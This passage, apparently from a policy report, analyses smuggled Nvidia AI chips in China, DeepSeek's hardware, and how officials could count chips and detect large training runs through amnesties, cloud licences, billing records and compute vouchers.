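Chips in a broker's warehouse are the least visible to officials. They use almost no electricity, and a broker that doesn't run a data centre has no reason to appear in a data-centre survey. If CNAS's figure of 100,000 H100s in stock was roughly right, brokers held enough for three clusters of 32,000. Officials could look for the chips in import declarations, invoices and brokers' stock records, but the chips might be sold before they finished. A developer could also buy from many brokers and install the chips just after an annual survey.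 Officials might spot a buyer accumulating thousands of chips in monthly invoice data, but only if the sellers entered the chip model and the buyer used one company name.

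## Why Beijing tolerates smuggling, and what counting the chips later would cost

Hundreds of traders deal in restricted Nvidia chips in China, some of them openly, and Chinese officials have mostly left them alone. One explanation is that Beijing would rather not have a record of the chips, even though it could easily find out about them. Smuggled chips help Chinese AI companies, and reselling them breaks US law but not, in itself, Chinese law, so officials have no duty to stop it. But a register of the chips would give American prosecutors and Nvidia evidence against the buyers and their suppliers.

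### How much the chips help

Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power on Epoch AI's median estimate, and some of the country's best-known companies may be using them. People familiar with the matter named Alibaba as one of several end customers of smuggled servers, according to Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026).

Prices also suggest that the chips are valuable. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025) found that Chinese buyers paid about 50 percent more than American buyers for racks of eight B200s. Gate of the Era and its affiliates sold nearly $400 million worth of these racks. At about $489,000 a rack, that is roughly 6,500 chips, or 15,000 H100e, nearly half of a 32,000-chip cluster.

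But black-market sales fell noticeably when Washington allowed the H20 again in July 2025, which suggests that many buyers were willing to settle for a weaker legal chip. Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the H20, which probably led some of them to buy smuggled chips again.

### Whether the chips are legal in China

Lawyers told Wu and Olcott that it is legal to receive and sell restricted Nvidia chips in China if the importer has paid the border taxes. State bodies have acted as if it is legal. A Reuters review published in the Taipei Times (2024) found that ten Chinese entities, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Hubei Earthquake Administration, had obtained such chips through tenders.

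The condition about taxes matters because Chinese law defines smuggling as evading Chinese customs. China charges no ordinary duty on most processors and servers, so the main border tax is 13 percent value-added tax (VAT), which the consignee must pay under the customs administration's 2024 tax rules. A broker who hides a server or lies about its value may have smuggled it under Chinese law, but one who declares it honestly and pays the VAT has not, even if the export broke US law. Carrying chips in a suitcase for resale is also illegal, because the *Customs Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2016) limits goods in luggage to reasonable quantities for personal use.

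Buyers can be liable too. Article 155 of the Criminal Law, in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), covers people who illegally buy large quantities of smuggled goods directly from smugglers. The customs penalty rules on WIPO Lex also apply to people who knowingly buy from smugglers. A company that buys from a second or third broker is probably not liable, because it has not bought directly from the smuggler and may not know how the chips arrived.

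Sellers who don't issue invoices separately risk conviction for tax evasion. Since March 2024, courts have treated 500,000 yuan of evaded tax as a "huge" amount, according to PwC (2024). The tax evaded by hiding the sale of a single H200 server could exceed that amount if nobody had paid VAT at the border. A conviction also requires the evaded tax to be at least 10 percent of the tax the seller owed, according to the law firm Han Kun (2024).

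Anyone who imported an H200 into the mainland without Beijing's approval after January 2026 may have broken Chinese rules even if they paid the VAT, though it is unclear what legal force the instruction to customs agents had.

China's counter-sanctions laws protect Chinese companies from the effects of foreign law. Two decrees of April 2026 extended them, and they cover export controls as well as sanctions, according to Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026). Under Decree 835, the government can order companies not to comply with foreign measures that it considers improper. Since 2021, a Chinese customer has also been able to sue a supplier that cuts it off to obey such measures. It would be odd for Beijing to punish someone merely for breaking the same American rules, though the counter-sanctions laws don't excuse unpaid tax or false declarations.

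### Whether a register would expose anyone

American law applies to people who use the chips as well as those who export them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 764.2 Violations* prohibits anyone, including people outside the United States, from buying, storing, using or servicing an item they know was exported illegally. If a company declared 1,000 H100s with their purchase date and seller, it would give prosecutors much of the evidence they needed, although they would still have to prove that it knew about the violation.

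The Chinese company Sharetronic shows how ordinary paperwork can cause trouble. It sold 308 Supermicro and Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary in 2025 for about $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. Most of its invoices described the servers in general terms, but Bloomberg saw two that gave the models. After the Supermicro arrests, Sharetronic's shares fell by the 20 percent daily limit. The company says all its equipment came from legal channels.

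Suppliers also have reason to worry. In August 2026 Taiwan charged nine people, including Nvidia and Supermicro staff, over server exports to China, PBS reported. In October American prosecutors arrested the owner of a California company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). A list of serial numbers could be particularly damaging, because Nvidia could match each number to the chip's first buyer.

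Beijing could keep the register secret, which is the weak point in the argument. Customs officials already have to protect taxpayers' commercial secrets, and Decree 834 restricts foreign organisations from collecting supply-chain information in China, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). A secret register would expose companies only if someone leaked it, a foreign spy agency obtained it or Beijing had to show it to inspectors.

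Officials have not consistently avoided leaving written evidence, either. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved data centre plans that named restricted chips. Under one plan, the energy company Nyocor would install 250 H100 servers and lease them to the AI company Infinigence, according to The Decoder. If Beijing had a policy of keeping such chips out of official records, local officials either didn't know about it or ignored it.

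The CSIS paper *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to conceal its computing power from Washington, perhaps by putting clusters beside aluminium smelters. That would give Beijing a reason to keep information about its chips secret, but not to avoid having it, because Beijing would need to know where the chips were to hide them.

### Reasons for Beijing to act against smuggling

Smuggled chips compete with Huawei's, and the government is spending as much as $70 billion to support domestic chipmakers, according to Wang and Delach. They also describe a *People's Daily* commentary that asked how China could trust Nvidia without convincing proof that its chips were secure. The same worry should apply to smuggled chips. A commentary in the *Taipei Times* (2025) argues that Beijing raises such fears partly to give Huawei time to catch up, while knowing that Chinese AI relies on Nvidia. If so,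 tolerating smuggling is a reasonable compromise, because AI companies get some chips while Huawei keeps the large official contracts.

Lost tax is a weaker reason to act. If smugglers brought in 466,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the import VAT would be $1.9 billion over two years. The state has presumably collected some of that already, and business buyers can usually deduct import VAT from the VAT they owe on their own sales.

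Chinese customs has shown it can enforce its rules. During the port checks of autumn 2025, some officials also looked for false declarations on past chip imports, according to FT中文网. They investigated Tower Research Capital, an American trading firm, over $17 million worth of equipment that allegedly didn't match its declarations. Tom's Hardware's *New York firm faces China investigation over $17M advanced trading hardware smuggling* reports that officials left the equipment at the Shanghai Futures Exchange but told Tower not to remove it. The case may have had more to do with fair trading on the exchange than with AI.

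Hong Kong, which has its own customs service, seized 225,000 chips from a car at the Shenzhen border in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong customs busts suspected smuggled electronic chips* (2026). They were worth about $3.50 each, so they weren't AI accelerators. Neither case involved a mainland broker selling smuggled H100s or Blackwells.

### Toleration, encouragement or inability

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What has happened |
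|---|---|---|
| Officials can't stop the trade | Repeated raids, with sellers going into hiding | Sellers advertise on Douyin and Xiaohongshu |
| Officials tolerate it | They collect taxes but leave sellers alone | Customs did little before autumn 2025 if importers paid |
| Officials encourage it | Orders, funding or tax relief for smuggled chips | State bodies bought some chips, and US prosecutors allege that one buyer had military links |

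The least convincing explanation for the open trade is that Beijing can't stop it. China's censors can remove advertisements from social media, and Gate of the Era had registered its office in a government-run industrial park. Officials may find shell companies and private imports much harder to stop.

Toleration of smuggling fits the evidence best, at least until autumn 2025. Purchases by state bodies suggest that parts of the state went beyond tolerating it, but a university buying a few dozen chips isn't evidence of a national policy.

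It is harder to tell whether officials chose not to know. They may have deliberately left a question about chip models out of the 2025 census, or they may have cared only about replacing foreign chips when they designed it. An early draft of the census that asked for models, or an order telling inspectors not to write them down, would be strong evidence of deliberate ignorance. Without such evidence, indifference explains the missing information just as well.

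### What to do with the chips under a limit

If Beijing later agreed to limit compute, it would need the information it had not collected. Owners would have reasons to hide their chips, such as unpaid tax, fear of American sanctions or the risk of losing valuable equipment. For older chips, the three-year limits on customs audits and marketplace records might also have passed.

Confiscation would cost the state least, but it would give owners the strongest reason to hide their chips. It would probably also require a new law for chips whose importers had paid their taxes. Buying 466,000 chips would cost $52 billion at the October 2026 asking price for H200 servers, about $112,500 per chip, though older chips would be cheaper and Blackwells more expensive. A generous price would also encourage brokers to bring in more chips to sell to the government.

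Licensing by use would let owners keep their chips for inference but require permission for large training runs. Owners would lose much of their reason to hide the chips, but officials would still have to know where the chips were. An amnesty could produce a list of locations, so the two measures would work best together.

### How an amnesty could work

The owner of the chips and the operator of the data centre housing them should both have to declare them, so that officials could find omissions by comparing the two declarations. Brokers would declare unsold stock. Each declaration would list the chips' model, quantity, serial numbers, location and current user. To protect suppliers, it would leave out the seller and the route into China. The amnesty should cover only chips already in China on the day it is announced. Requiring invoices to prove the date would exclude owners who had bought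 without them, so officials might have to accept photographs or job logs.

China's tax law offers a model for the domestic part of an amnesty. First-time tax evaders can generally avoid prosecution if they pay the tax, the late fees and an administrative penalty after the authorities demand payment. The amnesty could also waive the penalty and extend the same treatment to false customs declarations.

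Beijing would find it harder to protect companies from American sanctions. It could forbid companies in China to give the register to American officials, and it has begun to use such powers. The commerce ministry issued its first formal blocking order against US measures in May 2026, according to the law firm Fangda. But Washington could still blacklist a company or charge its executives if they travelled abroad. Companies with large foreign businesses, such as Alibaba, would therefore risk the most by declaring their chips, while those already on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, would risk less.

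Only the US government could remove that risk. vLex's *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties* bans the use of illegally exported goods "unless valid authorization is obtained", so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could authorise owners to keep using declared chips. BIS's *§ 764.7 Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, which deals with goods already in Libya, may be a precedent. BIS would have to publish the authorisation before the declarations began, because otherwise owners would have to confess without knowing whether they would be pardoned. It could also let Nvidia repair declared chips, which would give owners a practical reason to declare them. Washington might refuse because the arrangement would reward people who broke its law, but it would get a count of chips that it can't currently trace.

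Foreign inspectors would need to check the register without learning who had diverted each chip. Chinese officials could cover the original labels, attach tamper-evident seals with new numbers, and keep the list that links the new numbers to the serial numbers. Scrambling the serial numbers would not be enough, because Nvidia could scramble its own list in the same way and look for matches.

### How many chips could stay hidden

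The 32,000-chip cluster equals 4.8 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute. The table shows how much compute would go undeclared at different rates of hiding, with the equivalent number of clusters in brackets.

| Smuggled stock (H100e) | 5 percent hidden | 20 percent hidden | 50 percent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 14,500 (0.5) | 58,000 (1.8) | 145,000 (4.5) |
| 660,000 | 33,000 (1.0) | 132,000 (4.1) | 330,000 (10.3) |
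| 1.6 million | 80,000 (2.5) | 320,000 (10) | 800,000 (25) |

Nobody knows which column is most realistic. Suppose large data centres hold 70 percent of the smuggled compute and declare 95 percent of what they hold, while small users and brokers hold the rest and declare half of theirs. Then 18.5 percent of the smuggled compute would stay hidden, or about 122,000 H100e on the median estimate. Small users and brokers would hold four fifths of the hidden compute.

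A developer would still have to gather those chips. At 250 per purchase, it would need 128 purchases to reach 32,000, and the grid company would notice the load if all the chips were at one site. An amnesty that missed a fifth of the chips could therefore still prevent a secret run of 10^26 operations if officials also watched electricity use and large resales.

The largest training runs need more chips. CSIS estimates that leading American runs use about 100,000 GPUs and expects clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. Matching those numbers with H100s would take 15 to 76 percent of the median estimate of the smuggled stock. The draft treaty's stricter limit of 10^24 operations would be much harder to enforce, because about 320 H100s could reach it in 90 days. That is 0.05 percent of the median estimate, and an amnesty would probably miss more chips than that.

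## DeepSeek's chips and the state's response

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company whose R1 model made it China's best-known AI developer in January 2025. Estimates of how many AI chips it has range from a few thousand to 60,000, and American officials accuse it of training on smuggled chips. It has closer dealings with the Chinese government than most companies of its size, so if officials know any private firm's chips in detail, they should know DeepSeek's.

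### One training run or everything the company owns

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by Liang Wenfeng that bought chips well before the export controls. According to Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), the fund's first cluster had 1,100 GPUs and its second about 10,000 A100s.

In its December 2024 paper on the V3 model, DeepSeek said it had used 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or 57 days of continuous work. The figures are plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each parameter the model uses for that token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To finish in the reported time, each chip would have had to do about 330 trillion useful operations per second, a little below the 400 trillion that is realistic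 for an H100.

But the V3 paper covers only the final run. Allen, a CSIS researcher, told a House committee that it left out hundreds of earlier experiments. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that a final run may use a fifth or less of a project's computing. If V3's final run used a fifth, the whole project took about 14 million chip-hours, or 1,600 H800s running for a year. The V3 paper is therefore equally consistent with DeepSeek owning 3,000 chips or 50,000.

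The figure of 50,000 comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about that many Hopper chips. It counted about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, some of them still on order, though some people took the figure to mean 50,000 H100s. The Hopper chips would equal only about 24,500 H100e, because the H20 is much slower at arithmetic than the H100. SemiAnalysis also counted 10,000 A100s, for a total of 60,000 chips, and said DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used them for trading as well.

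Most of these chips would have been legal when DeepSeek or High-Flyer bought them. Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, would suggest a breach of the export controls, and only if they were in China.

The US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleged in April 2025 that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China. That could be true without smuggling, since the US restricted the H800 and H20 after Chinese companies had bought them. The committee also drew on SemiAnalysis, so its report is not independent confirmation. Nvidia replied that it followed the US government's directions on what it could sell and where.

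Two months later a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get more chips. Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek has said very little about its chips. In September 2025, in material accompanying a *Nature* article about R1, it acknowledged owning A100s and said it had trained R1 itself on 512 H800s.

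### Smuggled Blackwells

In December 2025, The Information, citing six people, reported that DeepSeek was training its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, the chips went legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then dismantled the servers, took them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the chips left only after server companies had inspected them.

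Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of data centres built to deceive it and then smuggled elsewhere. It called the idea far-fetched but promised to follow up any tip. The allegations about replica servers in the Supermicro case make the idea seem more plausible.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to Arab News, the official said the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of their use. The official didn't explain how the government got this information, and Nvidia declined to comment. It is unclear whether the official had evidence other than The Information's six sources. If not, the two accounts don't support each other.

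### The leaked investor meeting

In July 2026 a transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors spread online. Liang seems to have held the meeting between late April and late June, because he mentions a model release in April and another planned for June. The copy on the Chinese financial site Gelonghui carries a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. But Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of his comments. That suggests much of the transcript is real, although some names are garbled and some numbers may be wrong too.

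Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalents", most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. More large batches were coming, "basically all" from Nvidia. Huawei had also allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, far fewer than it gave the big internet companies. Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. He didn't specify whose rules the chips broke. He probably meant American export controls, but he could also have meant H200s bought without Beijing's approval.

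| Claim | What it covers | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s (DeepSeek, 2024) | The final training run of V3 | 2,048 |
| 50,000 Hopper chips (SemiAnalysis, January 2025) | Chips shared with High-Flyer, including some on order | 24,500 |
| Several thousand Blackwells (The Information, December 2025) | Chips for training the next model | 7,000 to 11,500, if 3,000 to 5,000 chips |
| 20,000 "H-equivalents" (leaked transcript, 2026) | DeepSeek's total in spring 2026 | 20,000, if "H" means H100 |
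| 16,000 Ascend 950s (leaked transcript, 2026) | Huawei's allocation | 8,000 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that an Ascend 950 has about half the performance of an H100.

Several of these claims can be true together. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 2,048 chips while owning many others, and the Blackwells could be among the 20,000 H-equivalents. If most of the 20,000 arrived in spring 2026, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before that, which could include about 4,000 Blackwells but little else.

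The SemiAnalysis estimate is harder to reconcile with Liang's figure, because it gives DeepSeek more computing power in January 2025 than Liang claimed more than a year later. Liang may have left out chips that belong to High-Flyer, and some of the H20s may never have arrived, because Washington halted sales in April 2025. Liang also had reason to give a low number, since he was asking investors for money to buy chips. Or the SemiAnalysis estimate may be too high.

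Rented chips probably explain little of the gap, because Liang said DeepSeek had built all of its clusters itself.

### What V4 was trained on

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. The V3 paper named the company's chips, but the V4 report does not, as the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out. Outsiders therefore have to use other evidence to work out which chips V4 was trained on.

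Huawei said it had adapted its whole range of Ascend systems to run DeepSeek's finished V4 model, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). DeepSeek expected to cut the price of V4-Pro, the larger version, once Huawei could make more chips.

The role of Huawei's Ascend chips in training is much less clear. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training, which could mean part of pre-training, post-training or both. Pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens, takes most of the computing in a final run. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, improves the model's answers. Much of it is similar to inference, which suits Huawei's chips better than pre-training does. Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Ascends could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, but finds no proof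 that DeepSeek used Huawei chips to pre-train V4.

The Shenzhen government announced that 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had been used to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model. This success was widely reported, but a Huawei-led team did the work, not DeepSeek, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, notes that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training.

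DeepSeek's plans also suggest that it pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips. Liang expected Huawei to deliver training chips no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that the next model, V5, would be the first to use Ascend 950s as its main training hardware.

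It is less certain that those Nvidia chips were Blackwells. Liang said DeepSeek's models have around 50 billion active parameters. If DeepSeek trained V4 on 35 trillion tokens, the amount the delivery company Meituan disclosed for a model of similar size, pre-training took about 10^25 operations. Four thousand Blackwells could do that in about a month, but the 2,048 H800s from the V3 run could do it in about five months, so DeepSeek could have trained V4 without newer chips. The evidence for Blackwells comes from the unnamed sources and the American official.

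By this estimate, the runs for V3 and V4 each used more than the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations but fewer than 10^26, so a government that looked only for runs of 10^26 or more would have missed them.

### What the Chinese government did

Beijing embraced the company early. Officials invited Liang to comment on government policy at a symposium in January 2025, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. In February he attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and technology executives, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

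Restrictions followed within weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding some of their passports. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were also screening investors who wanted to meet its managers.

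The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the government had also encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's release. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but the two companies could not complete a successful run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. The Council on Foreign Relations says DeepSeek later optimised V4 for Ascend inference, reportedly at Beijing's direction.

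Yet Beijing was willing to let DeepSeek buy American chips. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the industry and commerce ministries had approved its purchase of H200s, while the NDRC was still deciding the conditions. DeepSeek was also an intended buyer in July's smaller, training-only allocation.

Chinese officials said little in public about the smuggling allegations. After the February accusation, China's embassy in Washington objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and to American export controls, according to Deccan Herald. No Chinese agency appears to have announced an inquiry into DeepSeek's chips.

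### Whether officials knew what DeepSeek had

Officials could have taken all of these steps without a list of DeepSeek's chips. Travel limits require the names of important employees. An order to favour Ascend requires only a general idea of what the company uses, and Huawei can report how many Ascends it has supplied. To approve an H200 purchase, the NDRC needs to know how many chips DeepSeek wants. It could have required DeepSeek to list all its existing chips first, but there is no public evidence that it did.

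The data centre in Inner Mongolia is more likely to appear in official records. A Blackwell is rated at about 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, so 4,000 Blackwells would draw around 9 megawatts with cooling. That is 36 times the threshold for a separate entry in the industry ministry's annual survey, and very close to the level at which provincial officials review a project's energy use. If the American official was right about the site, the local grid company must know its load, and the region's planners probably have a file on the building. Neither record would necessarily show that the chips were Blackwells.

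State investors may have had a more direct source. The national AI investment fund took a stake of about 0.28 percent in DeepSeek's first funding round, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). If its staff attended Liang's meeting, they heard the total of 20,000 and the remark about noncompliant chips. The host asked attendees not to share sensitive details such as the number of cards. It is unknown whether fund staff attended or whether the fund told any ministry what was said.

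So some officials probably had a rough idea of DeepSeek's computing power, and a few may have known much more. The public evidence shows only that they could have asked. DeepSeek would be unusually easy to question, because it builds its own clusters and depends on the state for H200 approvals and, indirectly, for Huawei chips. From February 2026, officials also had a public accusation that named the chip and the region. If they still didn't ask, they were choosing not to, which would fit Beijing's general tolerance of smuggling. Or they may have asked privately and kept the answer to themselves.

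Any answer about how many chips DeepSeek had would have gone out of date quickly. Liang told investors that spending 20 billion yuan on chips in 2026 would be an excellent result for the purchasing team. At the October price of 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server, that would buy about 27,000 H200s, enough to more than double what he said the company had in the spring.

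## Cloud licences and real-name rules

DeepSeek builds its own clusters, but many Chinese developers rent some or all of their chips. Rented chips should be easier for the state to track, because the provider needs a telecoms licence, has to know who its customers are, and usually has to measure their usage to bill them.

### The licence and the annual report

China treats data centre services as a telecoms business, so a company needs a licence to sell them, according to *A Legal Guide to the Internet Data Center Industry* (2023), a handbook by the law firm Zhong Lun. The industry ministry's 2015 telecoms catalogue lists "internet data centre business" as a value-added service. This category covers renting out rack space and maintaining customers' servers. Cloud computing belongs to a subcategory called internet resource collaboration, which means giving customers storage and computing over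 a network on demand.

A provider that operates in one province gets its licence from the provincial communications administration, which reports to the industry ministry, MIIT. A provider that operates in two or more provinces applies to MIIT. Under the ministry's 2017 licensing rules, licence holders report in the first quarter of each year on their business, networks, staff, service quality and security measures. Officials then check a random sample on paper, on site or by monitoring networks. The rules don't mention chips or customers' usage, but licence holders must also report any other information the licensing authority requests, so officials could ask for both without a new law.

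Licensed data centres must also run a security system that sends the regulator basic details of their machine rooms, customers and internet addresses. The system's main purpose is to find illegal content. Energy inspectors also visit larger sites, but they check electricity use rather than what the servers are doing. In 2026 Shanghai's inspections covered computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, or about 2 megawatts, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026).

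The most useful records may be those kept under data security guidance for licensed data centres, *互联网数据中心客户数据安全保护实施指引* (2025), which MIIT appears to have issued. Under the guidance, a provider that sells or leases servers should keep a ledger of their brand, model, main performance figures, purchase date and source. These ledgers could supply the chip models missing from the 2025 census and, if filled in honestly, would also identify the supplier of any smuggled servers. Providers of computing services should also monitor usage in real time and be able to suspend customers' resources if they spot something abnormal. But security incidents are the only thing they have to report to the telecoms regulator.

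### Identity checks and logs

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The identity and log-keeping duties date from the original 2016 law.

Under Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law, network operators must "require users to provide their true identity information" and refuse service to anyone who won't (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, CSET translation, 2026). The article lists services such as network access, domain names, phone lines and messaging, but not rented computing. The omission probably matters little, because the 2015 Counterterrorism Law requires internet companies in general to check customers' identities, and the big Chinese cloud companies verify customers before renting them servers.

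Article 23 requires network operators to record "network operational status and cybersecurity incidents" and keep the relevant logs "for no fewer than six months". The law's definition of network operators includes network owners, so the requirement should also apply to a company running its own cluster. But a network log may show only connections and faults, not which job ran on which chips.

An operator that neglects its logs can be fined 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, or up to 500,000 if it refuses to correct the problem. A provider that serves unidentified customers can also lose its business permits, which is a much bigger threat. The law firm CMS points out that companies may also need their logs to show that they deserve a lighter penalty after an incident.

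Article 30 requires operators to help the police and state security agencies protect national security and investigate crimes. Under Article 32, regulators may use information they obtain through cybersecurity work only for cybersecurity. On paper, MIIT would therefore need another legal basis for using these logs to enforce a cap on training.

### What the provider can see

How much a provider knows depends on what it rents out. One licensed data centre in Beijing's Fangshan district has hosted racks for a single unnamed internet company since 2021 under a ten-year contract, according to a company filing in China Securities Journal (2026). The two companies agree the bill every month. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告(2026年)* (2026) explains that data centres normally charge for racks, space and bandwidth, while clouds charge by machine type and rental time. A data centre that rents out racks can therefore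 house a large cluster without knowing much about its chips.

| Information | Provider rents out racks | Provider rents out its own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Yes | Yes |
| Number and model of chips | Only if the customer discloses them or staff look | Yes |
| Chip-hours | No, but power use gives a clue | Yes |
| Traffic between servers | Usually not | Yes, if it runs the network |
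| Traffic to and from the site | Usually | Usually |
| Power use | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's code and data | No | Not without consent |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that most cloud companies already collect nearly everything in the last column except code and data, because they need it for billing and maintenance. The paper proposes using this information to classify a customer's work as training or inference and to estimate how much computing it took.

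The provider's first clue is the order, since a customer who wants thousands of chips on one fast network for two months is probably planning a large training run. Once the work begins, the provider can look at network traffic and check for the daily rise and fall in load that is typical of a chatbot. During training, the servers exchange large amounts of data with each other in regular patterns, which reflect how the developer has divided the model among them. They communicate little with the internet, whereas a chatbot's servers constantly exchange data with users.

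Software can learn these patterns. In one test cited by Heim and colleagues, classifiers told apart AI jobs using ten different model designs with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers produced most of the test data by running standard jobs themselves, and that even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer. A customer could disguise training by slowing it down or adding traffic, but the lost efficiency would be expensive on a run costing tens of millions of dollars.

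### Renting 8,000 chips for 60 days

Suppose a developer rents 8,000 H100s, in 1,000 eight-chip servers, from 1 March to 29 April. The provider knows the company's name and the hardware from the first day. By the end, its billing system shows:

8,000 chips × 24 hours × 60 days = 11.52 million chip-hours

The number of operations is less certain, because it depends on how efficiently the chips worked.

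| Assumption | Operations |
|---|---|
| Efficiency implied by an example in Heim and colleagues | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Peak 16-bit speed throughout | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Peak 8-bit speed throughout | 8.2 × 10^25 |

The bill alone therefore proves that the developer did not reach 10^26 operations on these chips. But if each chip performed 400 trillion operations per second, a training run would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations on the fourth day. The whole run would probably use more compute than DeepSeek used to pre-train V4.

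Traffic and power data would show whether it really was a training run. Training data can arrive in a few large transfers, while answers to questions go out continuously to many users. The servers would also draw about 8 megawatts almost without a break during training, apart from the brief dips. The total amount of internet traffic would be a poor guide, because it could be similar either way. A training set of 35 trillion tokens takes up about 140 terabytes, at four bytes per token. If the developer instead used the chips to answer questions, and each chip wrote 1,000 tokens a second, they would send out about 170 terabytes in 60 days.

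The provider could work all this out within days, but it has no routine duty to tell anyone. Its next annual report would not be due until the first quarter of the following year, and it could legally have deleted the network logs for the entire run by the end of October. Chinese accounting rules require companies to keep invoices for 30 years, so officials could reconstruct the chip-hours from a detailed invoice, but far too late to stop the run.

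### Compute vouchers

Some cities pay part of a developer's rental bill through compute vouchers, which gives the developer a reason to show officials what it rented. *算力租赁“炙手可热”* (许 and 刘, 2025) reports that Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year in "training power vouchers". A company, university or research institute that rents AI computing to train large models can recover up to half the contract's value, capped at 10 million yuan. About 40 firms received the first batch, worth nearly 200 million yuan, in March 2025, according to *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026).

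Beijing's Yizhuang development zone refunds 30 percent of computing costs, or 40 percent if the chips are Chinese. Hangzhou refunds 20 percent, or 30 percent if the chips are Chinese. To pay the right amount, officials need to know who rented the computing, what it cost and where the chips came from. In Shenzhen they also need evidence that the customer used it for training, so a voucher claim there is one of the few routine records that link a named company to a training job. Similarly, Shanghai's data bureau and telecoms regulator require companies that want to rent through the city's platforms to have a definite need for computing and a development plan.

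But the payment limits make vouchers a poor record of the largest runs. At an assumed 15 yuan per chip-hour, renting 8,000 H100s for 60 days would cost about 173 million yuan. A 20 million yuan contract, which is enough to get the maximum payment from Shenzhen, would rent only about 930 of those chips for that long. A developer with several contracts could claim for one of that size and leave out the rest.

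The voucher schemes are also small. If Shenzhen, Yizhuang and Hangzhou spent their full annual budgets at the rates for foreign chips, they would subsidise about 2.6 billion yuan of rental. CAICT puts China's market for AI cloud services to businesses at 80 billion yuan in 2025. The share may grow, since other cities also offer vouchers and a national guideline endorsed them in January 2026. A developer using smuggled chips might still prefer to pay full price rather than claim a voucher.

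### Developers that the records miss

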